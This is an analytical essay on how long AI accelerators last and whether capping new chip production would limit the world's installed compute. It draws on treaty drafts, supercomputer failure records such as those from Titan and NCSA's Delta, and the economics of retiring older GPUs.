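# AI Chip Lifetimes and Whether a Limit on New Production Limits Total Computing Power

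## The argument that limiting new chips will limit all chips

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, chips designed for the repetitive arithmetic these models need. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of accelerators for months, and only a few factories can make these chips. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would therefore regulate the hardware. One option is to limit how many new accelerators the factories make each year without restricting the millions already in data centers. Whether such a limit would eventually limit the world's total computing power depends on how fast the installed chips go out of service.

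In mid-2025, the Nvidia H100 was one of the most common accelerators, cost about $30,000, and drew roughly as much power as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, and the supplement sketches ways to prevent its creation. Accelerators outperform ordinary computer processors on AI work by a factor of tens to thousands. They also exchange data with one another much faster than gaming graphics cards do. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) distinguishes accelerators from gaming cards by this faster data exchange, since a large training run spreads its work over hundreds or thousands of linked chips.

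Accelerators vary widely in speed, so their computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same power, rather than by counting chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set the unit at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip three times as fast counts as three. They judge that memory and other features also matter, but less than speed. The installed stock is the total computing power, in H100-equivalents, of all accelerators in service at a given time. If a quota limited production to one million chips a year, the computing power it allowed would grow as designers brought out faster chips. Setting the quota in H100-equivalents would prevent this.

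### Flow caps and stock caps

A flow cap limits how much new accelerator capacity factories may produce in a period, while a stock cap limits how much capacity may exist, or be in service, at one time.

The world's stock of AI chips is like a reservoir that holds 1,000 units of water, gains 200 units a year from a river and loses some through an outlet. A flow cap, like a limit on new chips, restricts how much the river brings in. A stock cap limits the water level, and enforcing it takes someone who can read the level and open the outlet. For chips, that means knowing how many accelerators are in service worldwide and being able to make owners switch some off.

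New chip production can be limited in three ways. A freeze holds it at its present 200 units, a phase-down lowers it in steps, and a halt ends it. The effect of each on total computing power depends on how quickly existing chips go out of use. The table shows total computing power after five years, first if a fifth of it is lost every year and then if only a twentieth is.

| Limit on the inflow | Level after five years if a fifth leaves each year | Level after five years if a twentieth leaves each year |
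|---|---|---|
| Freeze: 200 units every year | 1,000 | 1,679 |
| Phase-down: 160, 120, 80, 40, then 0 units | 538 | 1,117 |
| Halt: 0 units from the first year | 328 | 774 |

At the faster retirement rate, freezing annual production keeps total computing power constant, and halting production cuts it by about two-thirds in five years. At the slower rate, a twentieth of the stock retires each year, so under a freeze the total keeps rising toward 4,000 units, where retirements equal production. Even a phase-down leaves more computing power than there was at the start, although production reaches zero by the fifth year. Only a halt guarantees that the total will not rise, and at the slower rate more than three-quarters of it remains after five years.

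Accelerators leave the total stock through retirement, which is the permanent removal of a chip from service for any reason. A government that imposes a flow cap controls how many new chips enter the stock but does not directly control how many retire.

### Why count new chips

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts the production and trade of ozone-depleting substances. Because these substances came from a limited number of chemical plants, governments did not have to trace every refrigerator that contained them. A similar AI agreement would count accelerators as they leave the factory and let the old ones wear out.

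The chip industry suits this approach even better than the chemical industry did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that inspectors would need to watch fewer than 20 fabrication plants. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all the main processors for accelerators. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A country would probably need more than a decade to build its own version of this supply chain. China has begun to do so and already produces some notable AI chips, which Scher and colleagues think complicates monitoring but does not make it unworkable.

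Installed chips are much harder to track than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, draw on records compiled by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million accelerators to the company that owns them. Those records often don't show where the chips are, since the large sites Epoch AI had identified housed only 15% of them, though it had not looked for small sites. Satellites can identify a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling towers or large chillers. A facility with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges that tracking new production is "considerably easier" than tracking chips that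 companies have already sold.

### The argument in four premises

The case for watching the factories and nothing else needs more than convenience. It has to show that a limit on new chips becomes, after some years, a limit on all chips, and that this is enough to restrain AI development. Four premises lead there:

1. Governments can limit new production.
2. Installed chips leave service within a few years.
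3. They go on leaving at that rate once the limit applies.
4. The installed stock sets how far AI development can go.

If all four hold, whoever controls chip production controls the pace of AI development after a lag of a few years, without needing to inspect data centers.

This section assumes that governments can limit chip production. Doing so raises hard questions, such as whether the United States and China would agree on a limit and whether each could check the other's factories, but the answers don't affect how long a chip lasts.

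Whether installed chips leave service within a few years is a factual question. It depends on how long accelerators keep working and at what age their owners switch them off. Firms state in their accounts how many years they expect to use their equipment, but those figures are disputed.

Even a well-measured retirement rate would come from a period when owners could buy something better every year or two. Applying that rate to the period after a limit takes effect assumes that owners would keep retiring chips as quickly as before. They might not, because a company that could not get another accelerator would have a reason to keep one that still worked.

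The final premise concerns how much AI development the installed stock would allow if nobody added to it. This depends partly on usable compute, the part of the stock that a developer can put to a given task, such as one large training run. It also depends on effective compute, which is usable compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest of those rates, a stock that shrank by a fifth over a year could still provide 2.4 times as much effective compute as it did at the start.

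### What proponents have written

Only a minority of proposals for AI agreements include production limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found production caps in two. Most people who have argued for a cap or a complete halt rely on only some of the four premises, and several also want controls on chips already installed.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states most plainly that chips are short-lived. Its notes say that "the lifecycle of AI chips is typically only a few years," but give no figures to support this. The draft restricts sales of chipmaking machinery more tightly than sales of chips, and the notes give the short lifecycle as the reason. A country that bought chips and then quit the treaty would benefit for a limited time, whereas a country that had acquired the machinery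 could go on producing chips for many years. This comparison requires only that chips wear out or fall behind sooner than factories do, which is less than the four-premise argument requires. It doesn't establish whether the world's stock of chips would run down under a production limit.

Shavit had made a more guarded remark in 2023 about chips sold before any agreement, many of which governments might be unable to find or fit with monitoring features. Shavit wrote that their "importance may gradually decrease with Moore's Law," the long-running trend of engineers fitting more transistors on a chip. Old chips do become less important relative to new ones as long as factories keep producing faster models in growing numbers, but a flow cap interferes with that process. If production halted, the last accelerators made would remain the best in the world for as long as the halt lasted.

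*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of a cap. Governments would first define which chips count as high-performance. Chip-producing countries would then divide an agreed total among their manufacturers, each manufacturer would need a license to produce above set thresholds, and inspectors would compare tamper-proof records of every batch of wafers with factory output and shipping data. Regulators could raise or lower the quotas over time, partly in response to how many chips were already stockpiled. The paper's precedents are the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly quotas for controlled substances, OPEC's coordination of oil output and the 1933 US law that paid farmers to grow less. All three concern goods that are consumed when used, so limiting output soon limits supply. An AI chip remains available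 after use, so these precedents are weaker support for a production cap than they appear.

Scher and colleagues would also let the treaty's governing council limit annual production, with room for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications." A replacement quota holds the stock steady only if the council knows how many chips leave use each year. For example, the council might assume that chips stay in use for four years and set the quota at a quarter of the stock. If they actually stay in use for eight, only about an eighth of the stock leaves in a typical year, and half of the new chips add to the stock.

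A complete halt avoids this problem and is easier to check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists production maximums among the rules that factory inspections could enforce. It rates the technology for such inspections as of medium readiness, meaning it needs significant further work, and the technology for verifying that a plant has shut down as ready. In the notes to the book's treaty, a ban on all new AI chips is a fallback in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. The drafters prefer to let production continue under supervision because of the good the chips could do.

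Barnett and colleagues go furthest in relying on production limits alone. They describe a worldwide "Chip Production Moratorium" and write that controls on existing hardware, though helpful, "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades." They argue that the hardware dangerous AI requires may not exist yet, since forecasters expected AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If so, a halt would keep the stock of chips below the dangerous level, and it would matter little whether those chips lasted five years or fifteen. Their argument therefore does not rely on short chip lives. They wrote in July 2025 and acknowledged that the moratorium's effectiveness depends on how soon it begins, and factories have been adding to the stock since then.

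*We need a hardware moratorium now* (Knaan Harpaz, 2026), a February 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls for a full halt to the production and sale of accelerators for data-center training clusters, on the ground that a data center is easy to hide and a chip factory is not. Harpaz argues that the halt would cap the size of training runs, and expects the most dangerous capabilities to come from runs much larger than today's. But Harpaz concedes that existing stockpiles might suffice for dangerous training runs, and describes the moratorium as "a necessary measure, maybe not a sufficient one." Harpaz also argues that the economic cost is bearable because existing hardware would go on serving its current users and would give safety researchers enough for years of work. This raises a problem for any argument from short chip lives, since chips that last long enough to keep hospitals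 and weather forecasters supplied will last just as long for anyone training a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to find old chips because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are answering the objection that the search is unnecessary because new chips will soon "overwhelm the existing stock." Their draft requires governments to find and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, in addition to tracking new production. The objection assumes that production continues, so the case for finding old chips is even stronger under a tight cap on new production, when too few new chips would be made to overwhelm the existing stock.

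### What a chip's lifetime means

"Lifecycle" in the treaty notes could mean several different periods, and their lengths can differ by years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud company buys an H100 for $30,000 and installs it in a data center. Its accountants spread the cost over five years, charging $6,000 to each. Those five years are the chip's accounting life, and the chip itself doesn't change when they end.

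Two years later the chip is still running, though its value on the company's books is zero. A dealer would pay perhaps $3,000 for it, because newer accelerators do far more work for the same electricity. This loss of value is obsolescence. The chip still performs as many operations per second as it did on delivery and passes every test, so its physical life, the time until it fails and nobody repairs it, has not ended.

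The chip also earns 50 cents an hour from customers, and its electricity and upkeep cost 20 cents. Its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run, counting as a cost whatever more the owner could earn by using its power and space for something else. Suppose the data center has no spare electricity, and a new accelerator in the same slot would earn $3 an hour after all its expenses, including its purchase price. Keeping the old chip would mean giving up $3 an hour to earn 30 cents, so its economic life would be over even though it still made a profit by itself. If no new accelerator were available, the old chip would be worth running for as long as customers paid more than the 20 cents an hour it costs to run.

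An H100 counts as one full H100-equivalent in the installed stock until nobody runs it any more. Accountants can write it off and dealers can lower its price without reducing the world's computing power. Replacing it may not reduce computing power either, since a company in another country with cheaper electricity may buy the old chip and keep running it.

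## How long accelerators keep working

Records from large computing centers suggest that accelerators physically last much longer than the two or three years that press reports often give for data-center GPUs, although the records come from few places and mostly cover older chips. If accelerators did break down that soon, a limit on new production would quickly shrink the installed stock, even if owners wanted to keep using their chips.

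### What fails, and what happens next

A data-center accelerator has a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, on a circuit board that supplies power and connects it to a server. Fans or circulating liquid cool the accelerator, and any of these parts can fail.

Bits in memory occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or back. Error-correcting circuits can repair a single flipped bit but can only detect a double-bit error, which usually crashes the program using that memory. Nvidia's A100 (2020) and its successor, the H100, can then replace the faulty row of memory with a spare, up to 512 times. Heating and cooling can also loosen connections on the board. When one comes loose, the server loses contact with the card, and engineers say that the GPU has "fallen off the bus." *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), a study of a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs,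 identified four GPU faults that were recorded well enough to predict: a power error, two kinds of memory fault and overheating. Hardware accounted for only 41% of that cluster's repair tickets, software for 46%, and the building and its environment for the rest.

A faulty card leaves the installed stock only if nobody can return it to service or nobody tries. Restarting the job clears many faults. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering interrupted training runs, cites a report on 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarts resolved 73%. Other faults need a technician, who may reset the card, reseat a connector or change a part. In November 2024, a double-bit error crashed a job on an H100 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Staff took the server out of use and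 reset the GPU so that it would switch to a spare row of memory. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the server was accepting jobs again 19 hours later.

Large operators routinely repair failed hardware. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that Google uses to diagnose faulty machines, which cut downtime by 18.3% on its GPU platforms and 16.1% on its TPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2 to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. IBM's figure measures how much maintenance a cluster needs, not permanent loss, because repaired machines go back into service. If none did, between a fifth and almost half of the hardware would be lost within a year. Long service therefore depends on a supply of parts and technicians, which export controls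 can interrupt.

### Where "one to three years" comes from

The best-known estimate of a GPU's life rests on one anonymous remark. In October 2024, an investor who posts on Twitter as Tech Fund shared a screenshot quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google. The architect said of GPUs in constant heavy use for a year or two, "I think the lifespan will be three years at ..." Shilov's Tom's Hardware article, *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, reported this as a typical life of one to two years, and three at most, at the 60 to 70% utilization common in cloud data centers. Shilov added that the site could not verify the speaker's identity.

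In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the claim to the screenshot. Goedecke inferred from its format that the interview probably came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer technical questions. People who sound confident get more of that work. Goedecke accepts that the speaker was probably a Google architect, but doubts that someone who knew the company's failure rate would have offered a rough guess. The quote also doesn't make clear whether "lifespan" meant the time until a GPU breaks or until Google would want a better one.

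Shilov considered the claim plausible because modern accelerators draw 700 watts or more, and heat does damage electronics. The article supported it with Meta's published record of 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed 148 of those interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.3% of the number of GPUs in 54 days, or about 9% a year. Shilov called this the annual failure rate of the GPUs and tripled it to get 27% over three years.

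The arithmetic is correct, but the 220 figure counts interruptions to one job, not replaced GPUs. All 16,384 GPUs were working on a single calculation, so a fault in any of them could halt the rest and be counted. A restart may have cleared some faults, and one faulty card could have stopped the run several times. Zeoli (2026) makes the same objection in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, an investment newsletter, and adds that most GPU memory errors end with a remapped memory row and a restart. The replacement rate was therefore probably well below 9%. It could in principle have been higher, since technicians may also have replaced cards during planned maintenance, which the count excludes.

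### Fleets in which someone counted

Delta, a cluster at NCSA that serves university researchers across the United States, provides a count of replacements. Cui and colleagues examined system logs covering 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, both ending in March 2025. The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors. Of these, 8,863 were of the most common type, which users' faulty programs can trigger. Another 3,857 came from a small helper processor on the card, which generally works again after a reset or a reboot. Over those 895 days, staff replaced four A100s, all because they would no longer start. They also replaced two H100s with memory errors that the remapping mechanism could not fix.

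Those counts imply that 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s were replaced per year. Six replacements are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the H100s runs from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Even the upper end of that range is a third of the figure derived from Meta's interruptions.

Delta's GPUs were also under less strain than many commercial ones. The A100s averaged 51% utilization and the H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept both near 40°C. Before Delta opened, staff tested it heavily and replaced defective hardware. The count of six replacements excludes that period, when errors were about ten times as frequent as they were later. This fits the bathtub curve, the pattern engineers expect, in which failures are frequent at first, level off for years and rise again when parts wear out. The A100s showed no clear upward trend in their two and a half years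 of operation, so wear had not yet set in.

Memory looks like the weak point of the newer chips. Each H100 on Delta had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, 96 gigabytes instead of 40. The average H100 would still go about ten years between such errors, and the chip stayed usable after 92% of them. But both models have the same number of spare memory rows to replace faulty ones, and the H100s had eight failed remappings in under five months, while the A100s had none.

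Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 V100s, the generation before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, by Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, uses Summit's logs and sensor readings to study double-bit errors, which were rare but always ended the job. According to Zeoli, 0.4% of the cards had at least one such error in five and a half years at over 80% utilization. Heavy use evidently did not ruin these chips' memory, but the study covers only memory, so it doesn't give a replacement rate.

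A small test of much older cards suggests the same. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 V100s that data centers had discarded, built a cluster from them and ran language models on it for a year. The team warns that used GPUs may fail more often than new ones, so it stress-tested the cards, rejected the weak ones and provided 10% more GPUs than the work required. The cluster shows that discarded V100s that pass inspection can work for at least another year, but it doesn't give a replacement rate.

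### Titan's corroded resistors

The main evidence for short accelerator lives comes from Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, which ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 air-cooled Nvidia GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation. Others cite this paper for an average GPU life of about 2.8 years.

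Titan had manufacturing problems from the start. According to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*, the machine completed only 92 to 93% of its work in stress tests that required 95%. Over the years, Oak Ridge National Laboratory carried out two rounds of mechanical repairs on the GPU assemblies and one on their circuit boards. The wave of failures Titan is known for began in 2016, about four years after it opened. The laboratory traced these failures to a resistor on the GPU board that silver sulfide was corroding, not to the processor itself.

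Heat and heavy use made the problem worse. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet and warmed as it rose, so cards farther from the cold air failed sooner. Goedecke reads the published survival curves as showing that more than 95% of GPUs on the lowest and coolest of the three levels still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90% still worked in the best positions on that level and just over 60% in the worst. Titan supports Shilov's general point that heat shortens a GPU's life, but most of its well-cooled cards lasted six years despite a defective part.

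### A depreciation rate taken from Titan

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, uses Titan's 2.8-year figure to set how fast the world's stock of computing hardware wears out. If machines fail at a constant rate, that rate is one divided by their average life, so Epoch AI took the inverse of 2.8 years. The result is 0.36 a year, which the model gives as approximately 0.3 and uses as its default.

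Titan's data contradict a loss of 30% a year. At that rate, 88% of the GPUs would have failed within six years. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistics paper that reuses the Titan records, counts 19,319 GPUs after cleaning the data. Of these, 3,093 first failed with a double-bit error and 1,127 by losing their connection to the server. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these as the two major faults that could lead Oak Ridge to replace a GPU. Together they affected 4,220 GPUs, or 22% of the total. Over 100,000 GPU-years, that is about 4% a year.

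The most likely explanation for the gap is that 2.8 years is the average age at failure for only the cards that failed. Suppose that 10 of 100 light bulbs burn out within three years, at an average age of two, and the other 90 still work. The average life of all 100 bulbs must then be much longer than two years. Statisticians account for this by also counting the time that the surviving bulbs have worked, and the 4% figure roughly does the same for cards.

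Epoch AI says that some of Titan's cards failed much earlier than expected and that the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, "often beyond 3 years." The replacements plausibly did last longer, but none could have run in Titan for three years because it closed in 2019.

A breakdown rate of 0.3 is therefore much too high for current chips. It is more than 35 times the rate at which NCSA replaced its H100s, and it comes from an air-cooled machine with a defective component. A modeler could defend a similar number as the rate at which owners discard working chips to make room for better ones, but that rate might not apply under a production limit.

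### Old chips still at work

Statements from the largest operators also suggest that chips last a long time. In October 2025, the head of infrastructure at Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization. This is hard to reconcile with the anonymous architect's estimate of three years at most. But it shows only that some chips last eight years, because Google has not published how many chips of the same age have failed.

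In February 2026, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired an A100 server. The oldest A100s were then almost six years old. Goedecke is somewhat cautious about this claim because Amazon might have spare A100s to swap in when others fail. Technicians can also replace one of a server's several GPUs without retiring the server. Amazon's record therefore rules out mass retirement at three or five years, but it doesn't show how many GPUs have failed.

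Cloud companies eventually stop renting out old models. Zeoli reports that Microsoft's Azure withdrew the V100 in September 2025, when the model was eight years old, and that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on September 21, 2026, when that model was nine. Both companies had already dropped the K80 when it was about seven. These ages are approximate, and the P100 would have been ten if counted from Nvidia's announcement in April 2016. Zeoli writes that none of the three models was withdrawn because its chips had stopped working.

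Chips can also keep working after a cloud provider withdraws them. Cao and colleagues bought V100s that had come out of commercial data centers and put them back into use at their own site. Two large clouds stopped offering these models when they were seven to ten years old, but some of the cards will have run for longer elsewhere.

### When the software moves on

An accelerator can also become hard to use while its hardware still works. Programs use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's software platform, and Nvidia drops support for old chips in new versions of it. According to Zeoli, support for Volta, the V100's generation, ended with CUDA 13.0 in August 2025. Azure withdrew the V100 a month later.

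After support ends, a V100 can still run its existing programs with the older version of CUDA. It becomes harder to use over time, as developers write new AI software for newer versions and stop testing it on old chips. A cloud company whose customers expect current software then has good reason to retire the hardware, while an owner with capable engineers and one fixed task has much less reason to do so. Cao and colleagues wrote their own program for serving language models on V100s, splitting a model with 70 billion parameters into as many as 80 stages so that each GPU held only a small part. They judged the resulting speed competitive for commercial use.

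Unlike corrosion or worn memory, the loss of software support is a limit on service life that Nvidia controls. Nvidia could extend support if enough customers still depended on the old chips, as they would under a halt in production, because no newer models would arrive to replace those chips.

### Survival at three rates of loss

The available failure rates imply very different lifetimes for the same chips. The table shows the share of a group of accelerators still working after three, six and ten years if a constant fraction fails permanently each year. The lowest rate is close to what NCSA observed on Delta, the middle one is based on counting every GPU interruption in Meta's record as a permanent failure, and the highest is GATE's.

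| Annual loss | Working after 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 9% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| 30% | 34% | 12% | 3% |

Only the highest rate, which has the weakest evidence, would support the premise that installed chips are gone within a few years. Even at 9%, which probably overstates replacements, more than half the chips would still work after six years. At 0.5%, breakdowns would remove one chip in 20 over a decade, and almost all retirements would be owners' decisions.

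The ten-year column is the least reliable, because a constant failure rate leaves out the rise at the end of the bathtub curve. If accelerators failed at 0.5% a year for six years and then at 20% a year as they wore out, 40% would remain after ten years, about the same as with a steady 9%. Nobody has published replacement counts that would show whether or when modern accelerators wear out like this. Delta's counts cover two and a half years for the A100 and less than five months for the H100. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta must have far better records from their own fleets, but they have released only anecdotes and interruption counts.

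The newest systems are the least understood. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation in quantity in late 2024, so even the oldest of these chips have been running for only about two years. Companies pack dozens of them into a single liquid-cooled rack, and each chip draws more power and has more memory than an H100. Extra memory made errors more frequent on Delta's H100s. A leak or a blocked pipe could damage many chips at once, but liquid cooling can also hold chips at a lower and steadier temperature than the air that cooled Titan. Titan's resistors took about four years to start failing in large numbers, so a similar defect in accelerators installed in 2025 might not show up until 2029.

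## When an older accelerator stops being worth running

If breakdowns remove fewer than one accelerator in a hundred each year, as on NCSA's Delta cluster, most chips leave service because an owner switches off one that still works. An owner has reason to do so when the chip's economic life ends. In symbols, that life lasts as long as

R > C + V

where R is the chip's hourly revenue, C is its hourly running cost in cash (electricity, hosting, repairs and staff), and V is the hourly profit from the best other use of the same power and space. The chip's purchase price does not appear. The owner has already paid it and cannot get it back by switching the chip off, which makes it what economists call a sunk cost. The rule also leaves out the chip's resale price, since a sale doesn't retire the chip.

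### Where the rule comes from

Economists worked out this reasoning for buildings and office computers. Hulten and Wykoff (1980), in *Economic Depreciation and the Taxation of Structures in United States Manufacturing Industries*, treat the price of an asset as the present value of its services over the rest of its life. Depreciation is the fall in that price as the asset ages. It depends on markets as well as wear, so a building can depreciate while it stays in perfect repair. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, take a related definition from Hulten and Wykoff's later work. It measures how fast the rental value of an asset of fixed design declines with age.

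Whelan (2002), in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, added a rule for when the owner retires a computer. In this model, every computer needs support, such as technicians and maintenance, that costs a fixed share of its purchase price each year. At 15%, a $1,000 computer costs $150 a year to support. As faster machines arrive, the firm shifts staff and work to them, and the old computer contributes less. Once it contributes less than $150 a year, the firm scraps it, even though it still works. The firm retires computers sooner if support costs more or if new computers improve faster for their price.

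Mainframes fitted this account well. IBM sold its equipment with contracts to repair or replace worn parts, so wear cost the owners nothing. US government statisticians still estimated that mainframes lost 30% of their value a year, even after adjusting for the better quality of new ones. Whelan best reproduced the pattern of falling prices by assuming no physical decay and support costs of 17% of the purchase price.

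### An A100 in a data center with power to spare

Amazon began renting out the A100 in 2020 at $4.10 an hour. By September 2026, according to Zeoli, it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a decline of about 18% a year. Running one costs about 5 cents an hour for electricity and 36 cents for colocation, the fee for space, cooling and a power connection in somebody else's data center. That makes C 41 cents, so if there is no better use for the power, even the lowest rent is two and a half times the cost.

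If the rent kept falling at 18% a year, the number of years left before it reached the running cost would be

ln(R / C) / 0.198

where 0.198 is the continuous rate that corresponds to 18% a year. Starting from $1.30, the middle of the range, the answer is 5.8 years. The A100 would then be nearly 12 years old. The low end of the range gives 4.6 years and the high end 6.8.

These figures assume that customers rent the chip around the clock. At 70% occupancy, a rent of $1.02 an hour brings in an average of 71 cents an hour over the year, which still covers the cost. Rents also don't fall smoothly, so the date is only a rough guide. But at least one owner is planning on a long life for its chips. Zeoli reports that the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029.

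### The same chip where power is short

Suppose instead that the data center uses all the power its grid connection can supply. Installing a new accelerator now means removing old ones, so V is no longer zero.

Nvidia's GB300, from the Blackwell generation, is a likely replacement. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the GB300 rented for $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year one. The paper also describes a guarantee under which Nvidia would itself rent a cloud company's unsold chips. In its example, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 an hour over six years, and a typical cloud company would break even or lose slightly at that price. The full cost of a GB300, including its purchase price, must therefore be roughly $2.36 an hour. The purchase price counts here because the owner has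 not yet paid it.

According to SemiAnalysis' rental market report *The Great GPU Shortage*, 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 GB300s, or 480 per megawatt. An A100 is rated at 400 watts. Doubling that to allow for its share of server, network and cooling power gives 1,250 A100s per megawatt. The table compares what one megawatt would earn with each chip.

| Chips filling one megawatt | Number | Profit per chip per hour | Total profit per hour |
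|---|---|---|---|
| A100s renting at $1.30 | 1,250 | $0.89 | $1,110 |
| GB300s renting at $4.00 | 480 | $1.64 | $790 |
| GB300s renting at $6.75 | 480 | $4.39 | $2,110 |

An owner would keep the A100s if GB300s rented for $4.00 an hour, but replace them if GB300s rented for $6.75. Nishball and colleagues expect one-year rents to fall from $6.75 as cheaper computing arrives, so that the average over a GB300's life is only slightly above $4.00. At that average, the owner would keep the A100s for now. But using the space for GB300s would be worth 63 cents per hour for each A100 removed, so the owner would retire the A100s when their rent fell to $1.04 an hour instead of 41 cents. A rent of $1.30 that falls by 18% a year would reach $1.04 in just over a year, but take almost six years to reach 41 cents.

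The gap in revenue per kilowatt between newer and older chips may be wider for a company that sells the chips' output than for one that rents them by the hour. If GB300s brought in four times as much revenue per kilowatt as A100s, a megawatt of GB300s would earn about $5,400 an hour after costs, and the company would replace its A100s immediately.

This comparison also leaves out some costs of replacement. Chips earn nothing while technicians refit a hall, and a hall built for air-cooled servers may need new plumbing for liquid-cooled racks. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026), an investment newsletter, argues that cloud companies rarely dismantle a rack, because keeping it on is better than switching it off as long as its income exceeds its running cost. The newsletter adds that lenders to CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, bar them from selling GPU servers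 in the ordinary course of business. But the argument about running costs holds only when the owner has nothing better to put in the rack's place.

Power shortages also come and go. Nishball and colleagues write that data-center capacity limited the growth of AI computing in 2025, but that chip production had become the limit by early 2026. When new chips are that hard to get, V falls back toward zero.

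### Why newer chips do more with the same power

The table shows how quickly older Nvidia accelerators fall behind newer ones across four generations. Its figures come from Cao and colleagues and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) |
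|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 16 | 900 | 300 |
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 2,000 | 600 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 192 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, compared with 400 for an A100, but it performs 1.8 times as many operations per watt. In a data center short of power, this efficiency matters more than raw speed.

Memory can matter as much as arithmetic. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model produces, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it fits on two H100s but needs at least nine V100s. Nvidia's H200 has the same power rating as the H100 but larger and faster memory. *The 1/W Law* (2026), an analysis of the energy that AI services use, estimates that on a model of this size the H200 produces 2.1 times as many tokens per watt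 as the H100, and the B200 2.8 times as many. These estimates use measured power for the H100 and projections for the other two chips.

Slow links hold back any job spread over many chips, and a V100's links carry a sixth as much data per second as a B200's.

Older chips also lack circuits for the shorter number formats that newer software uses. Nvidia introduced its 8-bit floating-point format with the H100, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook. Storing a model in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data that the chip must read for each token, and *The 1/W Law* estimates that it roughly doubles an H100's tokens per watt. Blackwell chips also support a 4-bit format. Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, performs 6.8 trillion operations per second per watt at 8 bits and 19.5 trillion at 4 bits, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Wccftech's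 *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon’s Custom AI Chips*.

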